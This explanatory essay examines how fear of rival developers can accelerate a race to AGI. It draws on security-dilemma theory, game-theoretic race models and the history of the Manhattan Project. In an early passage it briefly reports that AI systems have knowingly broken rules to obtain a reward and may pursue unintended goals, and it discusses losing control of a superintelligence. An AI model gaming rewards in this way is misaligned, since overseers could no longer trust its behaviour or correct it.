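# How fear of rival developers can speed up a dangerous race to AGI, and how to avoid it

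## What is a fear-driven arms race?

A fear-driven arms race is a competition in which each side builds faster than it otherwise would because it believes that a rival is about to get ahead. In AI, the usual reasoning is "if we slow down, they will win". For example, US Vice President JD Vance worried that an American pause for safety could leave everyone "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (the P.R.C. is the People's Republic of China). *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects more examples from both American parties. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of AI that does not quite do what people want. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has warned that a country behind China on AI will fall behind everywhere. These statements rest on beliefs about both China and AI, either of which could be wrong.

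### What the racers are after

The usual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. It might follow AGI quickly, because an AI that can do research can help build its successor. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and notes that estimates have since moved considerably earlier. A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable models of its time.

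Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers train these systems largely by rewarding good behaviour, but many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training, so a system may act quite differently once deployed. Rendall and colleagues also point to AI systems that have knowingly broken rules to get a reward. Nobody has a reliable method for aligning a superintelligence, and a faster race leaves less time to find one.

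A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals. This prospect is probably the main reason people feel they are in a race at all. Coming second would be a setback if AGI brought only higher profits and a better army, but it could end a country's independence if AGI let the first country to build it disarm the others. Whether AI could do this is very uncertain. Some analysts think a superintelligence might find an enemy's missile submarines or build a defence that stops every missile. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts, and others expect spies to steal the secret before the lead is worth much.

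In an arms race, each side builds up its power in response to the other's build-up, and a side's position relative to its rival matters more than how much power it has. In ordinary competition, a firm can lose a year and recover, and governments meanwhile regulate the whole industry, as they do with cars and prescription drugs. An arms race can start because one side mistakenly believes the other is racing. In the late 1950s, American officials feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour and expanded their own programme, though the United States was ahead.

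Arbel and Tokson think AI development is mostly ordinary competition, because it has no finish line and because knowledge leaks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, and said little about how it worked. The release still showed competitors that the approach could succeed, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1. On this view, a leader who speeds up tends to speed up the others too. The argument fits the record so far quite well. It is weaker for an AI that improves itself, where a small lead might compound. Arbel and Tokson doubt that it would, citing diminishing returns and limits on hardware and electricity, but people who fear losing the race have this case in mind.

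They also point out a difficulty in testing the race narrative, the claim that rivals are already racing to AGI and that the first to reach it wins lasting power. People who believe this claim may act in ways that make it true. It may be false when a politician first voices it and true five years later, partly because he voiced it.

### The security dilemma

Political scientists worked out how this can happen long before anyone applied it to AI. John Herz named the problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), and Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the account that most later writers use. A security dilemma is a situation in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other feel less safe and respond in kind. It develops roughly like this:

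1. No authority stands above states to enforce their promises, so each has to see to its own protection.
2. One state acquires arms to protect itself.
3. Its neighbours see that the same arms could serve an attack. They cannot read its intentions, and even if they could, a new government might have different ones.
4. The neighbours prepare for the worst and arm as well.
5. The first state knows that it meant no harm, assumes that everyone else knows it too, and so takes the neighbours' response as a sign of aggression. It arms further.

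Britain before the First World War shows the third step. It needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy of that size could also raid a coast or cut off a colony. When Germany built a large fleet, the British objected that it could only be meant for use against them. Jervis thinks the fleet was directed against Britain, but that the British overlooked how vulnerable German trade and colonies already were to the British navy. His example of the last step is Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, who told senators in 1949 that any nation that felt threatened by the new NATO treaty should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no man pursues.

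Two simple games help show how much of an arms race comes from fear. In the Stag Hunt, which comes from Rousseau, hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag and eat well. If one of them runs after a rabbit, he gets a small meal and the rest get nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does best by cheating a partner who cooperates. Below, "hold back" means taking the time that safety requires, and "rush" means skipping it. A 1 marks a side's best outcome.

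| Outcome for one side | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold back | 1 | 2 |
| It rushes, the rival holds back | 2 | 1 |
| Both rush | 3 | 3 |
| It holds back, the rival rushes | 4 | 4 |

In a Stag Hunt, a developer prefers to hold back as long as its rival does too. It rushes only if it distrusts the rival, so enough trust would end the race. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a developer is tempted to rush even when it fully trusts its rival to hold back, so reassurance is not enough. Repeated play can sustain cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma because a developer that cheats has to face its rival again, but a race for a decisive strategic advantage might not have a second round. The belief that the winner takes everything therefore makes developers both more afraid of losing and more tempted to cheat.

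Suppose a government in the Stag Hunt values the four outcomes at 4, 3, 2 and 1, from best to worst, and let *p* be the chance that its rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, and rushing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one half. If someone persuades the government that being left behind would mean subjugation, worth −5 instead of 1, holding back is better only when *p* is above seven eighths, even though the rival has done nothing new. A frightening speech can therefore both lower a government's estimate of *p* and raise the level of trust it needs before it will wait.

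Jervis points out that a hunter who says aloud that he doubts the others gives them a reason to doubt him. They become more likely to leave their posts, which gives him more reason to leave his. Fear can also keep people from considering some options. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It covered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but not if neither did.

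In most earlier arms races, the winner was at least safe from the loser, but a country that wins the race to a misaligned superintelligence may lose control of it, along with everyone else. If both sides feared this enough to consider racing each other worse than losing to the rival, they would be playing Chicken, the game in which a player who expects the other to charge ahead does better to swerve. It is unclear whether officials would rank the outcomes that way. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that governments might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to lag behind an enemy.

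### Spiral or deterrence?

In a pure security dilemma, both sides want only to be safe. Sometimes one side wants more than that, and the advice for avoiding conflict reverses. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) contrasts two models of how conflicts start. In the spiral model, which he associates with the First World War, each side overestimates the other's hostility and relies on threats, which confirm the other's fears. In the deterrence model, which he associates with the Second World War, an aggressor underestimates how willing its opponents are to fight, and their concessions encourage the mistake. Jervis admits that neither war fits its model very well. He thinks the Second World War would have happened even if Hitler and his opponents had read each other correctly.

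A spiral can also develop among rational actors. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* calls the security dilemma the rational foundation of the spiral model, because even states that want only security can have sound reasons to compete.

Jervis thinks people who argue over the two models mostly disagree about what the other state wants, though they often seem to disagree about human nature or the value of toughness. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of notes for students of American foreign policy, adds that firmness is safest against a state that is an aggressor and knows it. Concessions are riskier when the other side is strong, when its demands are illegitimate, or when what it gains would help it to take more. This last condition could favour firmness in disputes over AI, since better AI may help to build better AI.

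Jervis thinks governments overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, because leaders find their own position so reasonable that they cannot see how it looks from outside, read threats into partly cooperative gestures, and notice a new weapon more readily than a quiet withdrawal. He cites Richard Perle, later an assistant secretary of defense, who argued that the United States should arm when in doubt about Soviet intentions, because if the Soviets turned out to be peaceful it would only have wasted some money. This argument leaves out the possibility that arming would itself change what the Soviets did. The claim that racing China is a cheap precaution likewise leaves out how racing could change what China does.

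This argument has limits. Jervis acknowledges that scholars study conflicts more than peaceful relationships, so his impression of which error is more common may come from a skewed sample. He also warns that rising hostility does not prove that a spiral caused it. Japan and the United States exchanged escalating threats through the 1930s because their aims in China really were incompatible. Leaders who worry about spirals can also underestimate a real aggressor. British leaders who blamed the First World War on misunderstanding treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, with terrible results.

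Much of the dispute over AI is about whether the spiral model or the deterrence model fits China. Rendall and colleagues make a spiral argument. They think that Beijing does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence but may feel compelled to if the American narrative takes hold. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays they criticise, wanted the United States to stay well ahead and use part of its lead to work on safety. His plan makes most sense if China will keep racing whatever Washington does. Theory alone cannot settle the dispute, because the answer depends on facts about China's government. Still, slowing down for safety does not fit the deterrence model's idea of a "concession" well, because a country that delays a system it cannot control is protecting itself, however its rival interprets the delay.

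Where a government cannot settle the question, Jervis recommends combining firmness with credible reassurance, so that its policy would not fail disastrously whichever answer is right. He adds that neither officials nor academics have really worked out how to do this.

### Two races at once

Companies are racing each other to AGI, and so are states, though people often treat the two races as one. As of late 2026, the leading American companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and well-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. These companies compete for customers, researchers, money and the prestige of being first. The race between states is mainly between the United States and China, whose governments care about economic and military power. The field is wider than these examples. A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite counted 72 AGI projects in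 37 countries, though we can't tell from that count how many had a real chance of success.

The race between companies and the race between countries need different remedies. A government can impose the same safety rule on every company in its territory, so that none loses ground to a domestic competitor by obeying it, but no one can impose a rule on both the United States and China. Companies can then use the rivalry between countries as an argument against regulation at home. Arbel and Tokson quote American technology lobbyists who supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws, arguing that the country was in a race with China. A company can make the same argument even if it mostly worries about losing customers to a domestic competitor.

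### Three claims about fear

The argument that stoking fear of rivals makes AI more dangerous rests on three claims: fear speeds up development, leads developers to neglect safety, and blocks agreements. Any one of these could be true without the others. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction*, an early statement of the argument from 2023, makes all three.

To show that fear of rivals speeds up AI development, we would need evidence that someone changed a budget, a release date or a government programme because of a rival and would otherwise have left it alone. Fast progress is not enough evidence, since companies also have many commercial reasons to hurry. Arbel and Tokson expect that development would continue without a race policy.

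A frightened government could speed up development and still spend more on safety, although extra money does not make up for all of the lost time. Rendall and colleagues, however, expect a race to divert staff and funds from safety research and to encourage programmers to loosen restraints. Arbel and Tokson add that a rival may put real pressure on a developer, or may merely give an excuse to one that would have neglected safety anyway. If the rival is mostly an excuse, calming the fear would do little to change the developer's behaviour.

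An article in Harvard International Review describes a circle in which the race prevents a treaty, the lack of a treaty feeds suspicion, and suspicion speeds up the race. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would make it much harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research, and that the secrecy it encourages would hamper public debate about the risks. But the Harvard article also counts the treaties on nuclear proliferation and biological weapons as successes of the Cold War, when the rivals greatly feared both each other and the weapons. Any test of whether fear hinders agreements therefore has to separate fear of what AI might do from fear of who might own it, because fear of AI may lead governments to negotiate, while fear of a rival may keep them from doing so.

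## Why would fear of a rival make a developer less careful?

Fear of a rival gives a developer a reason to hurry, even if it also fears AI and so has a reason to slow down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model in which teams compete to build the first true AI. They all want to avoid a disaster, but precautions slow them down, so each has to decide how much safety to give up for a better chance of winning. Several later models of AI races start from this one.

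### How a lead pays for safety

The model has five rules:

1. Each team has a capability, which it cannot change during the race.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
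5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

Enmity, *e*, measures how bad a team thinks a rival's win would be, from 0 (no loss) to 1 (as bad as disaster).

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the lead is the difference between those capabilities. Complete safety lowers a team's capability by one unit, so a lead of 0.2 is a fifth of that reduction.

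Suppose the leader chooses a safety level of *s*. If the follower accepts second place, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*, because the leader's AI works with probability *s*. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − lead. It then wins, and its AI works with about that probability, so overtaking is worth about *s* − lead. Overtaking is the better choice when

*s* − lead > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > lead / *e*.

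The leader can therefore raise its safety only as far as lead / *e* before the follower is tempted to overtake. It has no reason to be less careful than that, so it chooses

*s* = min(1, lead / enmity).

Armstrong and colleagues state the same result. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) arrive at it as a special case of a more general model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*.

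With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses *s* = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If the leader took complete precautions, the follower would get 0.6 by waiting and nearly 0.8 by overtaking, so it would overtake. The leader would then cut its safety slightly to stay in front, the follower would cut its own in response, and so on. The cuts stop when the leader is at 0.5 and the follower at 0.3, because the follower then gets 0.3 whether it overtakes or not.

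The same formula gives the risk of disaster for other leads and enmities:

| | Enmity 0.2 | Enmity 0.4 | Enmity 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lead 0.1 | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Lead 0.2 | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| Lead 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Nobody knows how to measure a real developer's enmity or lead in these units, so the percentages are useful for their pattern rather than as forecasts. Doubling enmity does as much damage as halving the lead. Rivalry does no harm when a team has a comfortable lead over a rival that only mildly minds losing, because the team can then take every precaution.

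### What false alarms do

The teams in this model are never wrong about the lead, but the model is easy to extend to mistaken beliefs. Suppose the true lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.4, but both teams believe the lead is only 0.1. The leader then chooses *s* = 0.25, and the risk rises from 50% to 75%, although the rival is no closer and the technology is no more dangerous. The risk rises just as much if only the leader is mistaken. The leader still wins, by more than it expected, but it would also have won without taking the extra risk.

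Enmity has a less direct effect. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but in the derivation above only the follower's enmity matters. The leader cuts corners because of how badly the follower wants to stop it. A leader that talks about using its victory to dominate everyone else would therefore make its own position more dangerous by giving the follower more reason to gamble.

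Enmity is also the loss a team expects if its rival succeeds, divided by the loss it expects from a disaster. A follower that expects to lose 4 if its rival wins and 10 in a disaster has an enmity of 0.4. If it becomes convinced that it would lose 20 in a disaster, its enmity drops to 0.2. A leader with a lead of 0.2 can then take complete precautions, but only if it knows that the follower has changed its mind. Warnings about AI therefore lower enmity, while warnings about a rival raise it, which is one reason to distinguish the two kinds of fear.

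### When knowing more makes a race riskier

In the calculation so far, everyone knows everyone's capability. Armstrong and colleagues compare this with two other cases: one in which each team knows only its own capability, and one in which no team knows even that. They treat each capability as a random number between 0 and some maximum, µ. A large µ means that ability matters a lot compared with corner-cutting. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

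| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. A team in that position gains only a little from cutting corners, and the extra risk applies every time it wins. Once teams know their own strength, weak teams cut corners but strong ones don't need to. The danger then comes from weak winners, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When teams also know each other's strength, a strong team will cut corners if another strong team is just behind it. Close races are more common than races in which every team is weak, so public knowledge is the most dangerous case when enmity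 is high and µ is large.

The third row is an exception, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. When enmity is low and ability matters little, knowing the rival's ability can be safer than guessing it. Total ignorance is also hard to achieve. Armstrong and colleagues thought it described AI research in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. It does not describe companies well now that they can try each other's released models.

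The result also depends on the highest score always winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so that a state with a lower score sometimes wins. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead in score nearly guarantees victory. With luck added, two states that learn they are far apart compete less, while two that learn they are close cut corners. In an example with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6, the level at which a state that is 0.2 ahead in score wins about 77% of the time. If luck matters more than that, openness about capabilities makes the race safer.

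The more a small lead matters to who wins, the greater the risk usually is, even if nothing else changes, because cutting corners is then more likely to change the winner. So people who insist that even the slightest edge will settle the race may be encouraging recklessness, even if they say nothing about the rival.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects of information with historical cases. Before October 1957, the United States underestimated Soviet progress on satellites, and President Eisenhower did not treat his own programme as urgent. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, the United States hurried its first satellite into orbit by January 1958. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to build more. These cases fit the theory, but the researchers picked one for each combination of a large or small gap and public or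 private information, so the cases illustrate the theory more than they test it. The Sputnik case also shows that a government sped up, not that it accepted a higher chance of disaster.

Secrecy can also make restraint harder, so these models don't show that AI companies should keep everything secret. In them, each team makes its choice once and can't respond to the other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that watch each other and adjust their speed continuously. When a firm can hide its latest capabilities until it deploys them, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Although knowing how strong a rival is may provoke a race, seeing that it has slowed down helps to prevent one. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can get in the way of building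 trust.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models what would happen if every company immediately published its findings on capabilities. In the model, no company could get ahead, so they would all slow to the pace they would choose if they decided together. He cautions that real releases are late and incomplete, and that they also reach foreign rivals.

### How much trust does restraint need?

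The models so far let a developer choose any level of safety. If it can only hold back or rush, it faces one of the two earlier games, either the Stag Hunt, where enough trust prevents a race, or the Prisoner's Dilemma, where trust is not enough. Which game applies depends on how big the prize is compared with the danger that rushing creates for everyone.

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models this as a game between two countries. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk. Exactly one country builds AGI first and receives *A*, while the other receives *B*. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss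 *c*, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control or war.

For example, let *A* be 10, *B* be 2 and *x* be one quarter. Rushing while the rival holds back raises a country's chance of coming first from one half to three quarters, which is worth 2 points. With a small shared cost, *c* = 1, the payoffs are as follows, with the row country's payoff first:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
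| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Rush | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Rushing gains a point if the rival holds back and two points if it rushes, so both countries rush and end up with 5 instead of 6. If the shared cost is 4, the payoffs change:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| Rush | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a Stag Hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. A developer that holds back gets a payoff of 6 if its rival also holds back, but nothing if the rival rushes.

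The RAND payoffs also show how much trust is enough. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. A little algebra shows that holding back is the better choice when

*p* > (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) / *c*.

The top of this fraction is what a country gains by rushing ahead of a patient rival, and the bottom is the harm that rushing does to both countries. In the second table the fraction is 2/4, or one half, so a country should hold back if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to do the same. In the first table the fraction is 2. No probability can exceed 1, so even complete trust in the rival would not justify holding back.

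Beliefs about the rival therefore matter more in a Stag Hunt than in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A rumour that the other country has started to rush can set off a race in a Stag Hunt, but it changes nothing in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because both countries were going to rush anyway. Beliefs about the prize can also set off a race, by changing which game the countries are playing. If commentators persuade both governments that coming first is worth 20 instead of 10, the second table becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma.

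People often borrow the Prisoner's Dilemma from the nuclear arms race. A post on the forum LessWrong titled *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a simple nuclear version in which weapons cost 1 to build and a country that has them alone can take 2 from its rival. A country therefore gains 1 if it alone builds weapons, loses 1 if both build, and loses 2 if only its rival builds. This game has no penalty for the winner having hurried, which is *c* in the RAND model.

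*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence would be a Stag Hunt, or "trust dilemma", because a technology powerful enough to defeat every other army would also be a mortal danger to any country that lost control of it. In the paper's model, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table swaps these last two payoffs, which would contradict the paper's own definition.) With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

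However, Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which a country would not hold back. In their example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cared only about its own survival would go ahead. Restraint would make sense only if it were more than 90% sure that China wouldn't build superintelligence either.

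So within one paper, the trust a government needs before it will hold back ranges from about 11% to 90%, depending on how dangerous it thinks its own project would be. This means a race can be a Stag Hunt even if restraint is unlikely. If officials think they could probably control a superintelligence, they will demand very strong assurances before they wait.

A model's results also depend on which actions it allows. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a contest in which the United States and China can also sabotage each other. In this model, mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

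Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race, in which AGI may arrive in any round. Suppose both countries choose a pace at the start and keep to it. With the payoffs in the first table and a 10% chance of AGI per round, holding back is stable if it yields about 0.11 points more per round than rushing. If the chance is 50%, it has to yield a full point more. Holding back therefore gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. It may be hard from the start if faster development also earns more money before AGI arrives.

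Each country could hold back and threaten to rush permanently if the other ever rushes. This threat can work even when a country would gain in the short run by cheating, provided that AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and that the countries do better when both hold back than when both rush. Each country must also be able to tell whether the other has cheated.

### Is there one prize and one finish line?

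A race with a single large prize is the worst case for safety, but the real race may not be like that. Suppose the second country to reach AGI does nearly as well as the first, with *B* at 8 instead of 2. The gain from rushing falls from 2 points to 0.5. Even with the small shared cost of 1, the game becomes a Stag Hunt, and holding back makes sense whenever the rival is more likely than not to hold back. Abraham and colleagues say that the second mover could even have the advantage, because it can learn from the first. DeepSeek's quick response to OpenAI's o1 was a small example.

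Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever builds superintelligence first would win everything only if it brought a sudden leap in military power and defeated nuclear deterrence. Rivals could match a gradual gain or interfere before it was complete. With ordinary AGI, they think countries might gain more power by spreading it through their economies than by inventing it first. If so, a speech that presents every new AI model as a step towards a single decisive prize makes the race look more like a Prisoner's Dilemma than it is.

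In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the race has no finish line, so two firms can keep developing AI forever. Each earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's does. Meanwhile, a safety threshold, which represents the progress of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is beyond the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits.

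The outcome depends on the size of this risk. If it is low, the only equilibrium of the kind studied is for both firms to race. If it is high, pacing replaces racing as an equilibrium, meaning that both firms deliberately limit their speed so that safety work can keep up. A firm that is ahead may go some distance past the threshold, but then pauses until safety work or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria, much as in a Stag Hunt. Faster safety research favours pacing, but even very fast safety research does not rule out a race.

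The model shows that these firms can hold back even though they care only about their own profits. But if they think the risk is low, ordinary competition is enough to make them race, even without fear of a hostile rival, and calming people's fears would not slow them down.

Gan tries to measure how much of the rush comes from competition. In his model, a company speeds up mainly because it wants to win customers from its rivals and because it bears only part of the danger its speed creates for everyone. Three competing companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under a common rule. The chance of catastrophe is 75% in the race and about 4% under the rule. Gan attributes roughly 65% of this difference to competition, or 44% if the race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead.

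The 18 months and the 75% are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes how fast the companies race, then sets the strength of the contest to account for whatever speed the other motives don't explain. If the period were shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest would fit. The distinction between the two motives probably holds despite these weaknesses. Even if companies stopped caring who won, each would still go somewhat too fast, because the others would share the harm.

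### Does safety always cost speed?

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a developer gives up one unit of capability for each unit of safety. Much of the danger comes from this assumption. If researchers found a way to halve the capability lost to complete safety, the leader would choose a safety level of lead / (0.5 × enmity), as if its lead had doubled. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the risk of disaster would fall from 50% to zero. This is another extension of the model, but it fits Armstrong and colleagues' advice to direct research towards kinds of AI for which risk-taking brings little reward.

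Developers might respond to a gain in safety by going faster. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe examine when states deploy a risky technology before they have learned to use it safely. They find that making the riskiest versions safer can tempt states that aren't yet deploying them to start. This can cancel part of the safety benefit, or even leave everyone in more danger than before.

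In the same paper, a larger lead can sometimes increase the shared risk. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower waits unless it catches up. But a capable and very hostile follower may deploy something dangerous because it has no other way to win, and the shared risk then falls if it catches up. In the simpler model, a team this far behind never causes a disaster, because the leader always wins. A government that widens its lead over a capable and very hostile rival might therefore be less safe than the simple formula suggests.

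Emery-Xu and colleagues study a related problem, in which the loser's tests can cause disasters too. Each side then bears the full burden of its own precautions but provides only part of the overall safety. If neither side knows its capability, enmity is 0.9 and both contribute equally to safety, each chooses only 55% of the safety level it would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered, provided that level would be below the maximum.

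Even where a particular precaution costs nothing, racing leaves less time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that much of this research consists of studying current AI systems, for instance by testing them for dangerous abilities. If developers move on quickly, researchers have less time to learn from each generation. In Gan's model, devoting more computing power to safety is a poor substitute for time. Forcing every company to raise safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, far less than the common rule on speed does.

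Slower development isn't safer under all assumptions, though. Gan distinguishes the danger of training a stronger system from the danger of using a system of a given strength. If most of the danger comes from use and safety knowledge grows slowly, delay mainly prolongs people's exposure to that danger. Abraham and colleagues mention that rushing might not save a country time, because small accidents could provoke a public backlash that slows it down.

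## What happened when states misjudged a rival's weapons programme?

In the simple model of an AI race, a leader who wrongly believes that a rival is close takes unnecessary risks. Governments have made similar mistakes about weapons, and historians can now compare what officials believed with what the rival was doing. It is harder to judge how much each mistake mattered, because nobody can observe how the 1940s would have gone without the fear of a German atomic bomb.

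### The fear of a German bomb

Many of the first people to worry about a Nazi atomic bomb were physicists who had fled from Hitler. One of them, Leo Szilard, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years, according to Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022), an essay that compares AI with earlier arms races. In August 1939 Szilard helped to alert President Franklin Roosevelt through Albert Einstein, whose *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (1939) warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. Einstein's evidence about Germany was that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments. Einstein asked for fairly little: someone to keep the government in touch with the physicists,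 a supply of ore, and money to speed up university research. Roosevelt did not approve the programme that became the Manhattan Project until October 1941.

American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, just as the American bomb project moved from research to production. In June, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany. Compton assumed that German physicists were as able as his own and might have started earlier. Wellerstein thinks Compton's fear was genuine, but it also helped him argue for speeding up his own work.

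At almost the same moment, the Germans were deciding that a bomb was not worth the effort. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), they expected it to take three to four years, too late to affect the war, and they needed the workers and materials for other weapons. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) argues that there was no bomb programme to cancel. The Germans had a small nuclear energy project and never worked out how a bomb would function. The project's budget was roughly 10 million marks, about the cost of the electricity for a single American uranium plant. The historian Mark Walker, whom the paper criticises, disagrees and thinks the German scientists worked as hard as they could with the resources they had.

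Starting the Manhattan Project was still defensible. Popp and colleagues think that Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs if it had begun an all-out effort by about mid-1940, so the danger was real when the physicists first raised it. Belfield calls the race a mistake but says the physicists were arguably right to act on what they knew. Even a small chance of a Nazi monopoly on atomic bombs can justify a large project. The project leaders' slow response to better information is harder to defend.

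### Why the work went on

The Allies learned the truth about Germany's atomic programme over several years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, and US Secretary of War Henry Stimson still described a possible race after the British had stopped believing in one.

| Date | What the Allies knew or said |
| --- | --- |
| August 1942 | Rudolf Peierls and Klaus Fuchs, physicists in Britain, survey recent German journals and find little cause for alarm |
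| End of 1943 | British intelligence concludes that the German work is going nowhere |
| January 1944 | Groves agrees that a German bomb is unlikely but will not rule it out while any contrary evidence remains |
| February 1944 | Stimson tells congressmen that the United States is probably in a race |
| June 1944 | Stimson describes the race to congressmen in the past tense |
| November 1944 | Alsos, an Allied team searching captured German sites, finds that Germany has no bomb and is unlikely to get one soon |
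| Spring 1945 | Groves finally accepts this after the Allies seize Germany's remaining nuclear materials and scientists |

Some of the best evidence was in published research. German scientists published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, and Popp and colleagues argue that people with that much time for other research could not have been building a bomb. Soviet scientists drew the same conclusion from a German book on cosmic rays. But publications could also be meant to deceive. In March 1944, Robert Oppenheimer, who led the project's bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, saw a German paper that suggested ignorance of a crucial point and warned that it might be feigned.

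Groves was therefore right that the evidence was inconclusive. But spies can rarely prove that a secret programme doesn't exist, so a leader who insists on removing every doubt will keep racing almost whatever the spies report. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog adds that the uncertainty was convenient for Groves, because the possibility of a German bomb could justify nearly anything.

By mid-1944, the United States also had other reasons to continue the project. About 125,000 people worked on it, and the war with Japan was not over. In *Rotblat Account*, a passage from his 1985 essay about leaving Los Alamos, Rotblat also recalls Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

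Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos to stop Hitler from getting the bomb first. He left on Christmas Eve 1944, and no other scientist there quit because the German threat had ended. In his conversations with colleagues, the most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Others thought the bomb would end the war with Japan quickly and save American lives. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but were afraid of harming their careers. Rotblat considered these groups together a minority and thought most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

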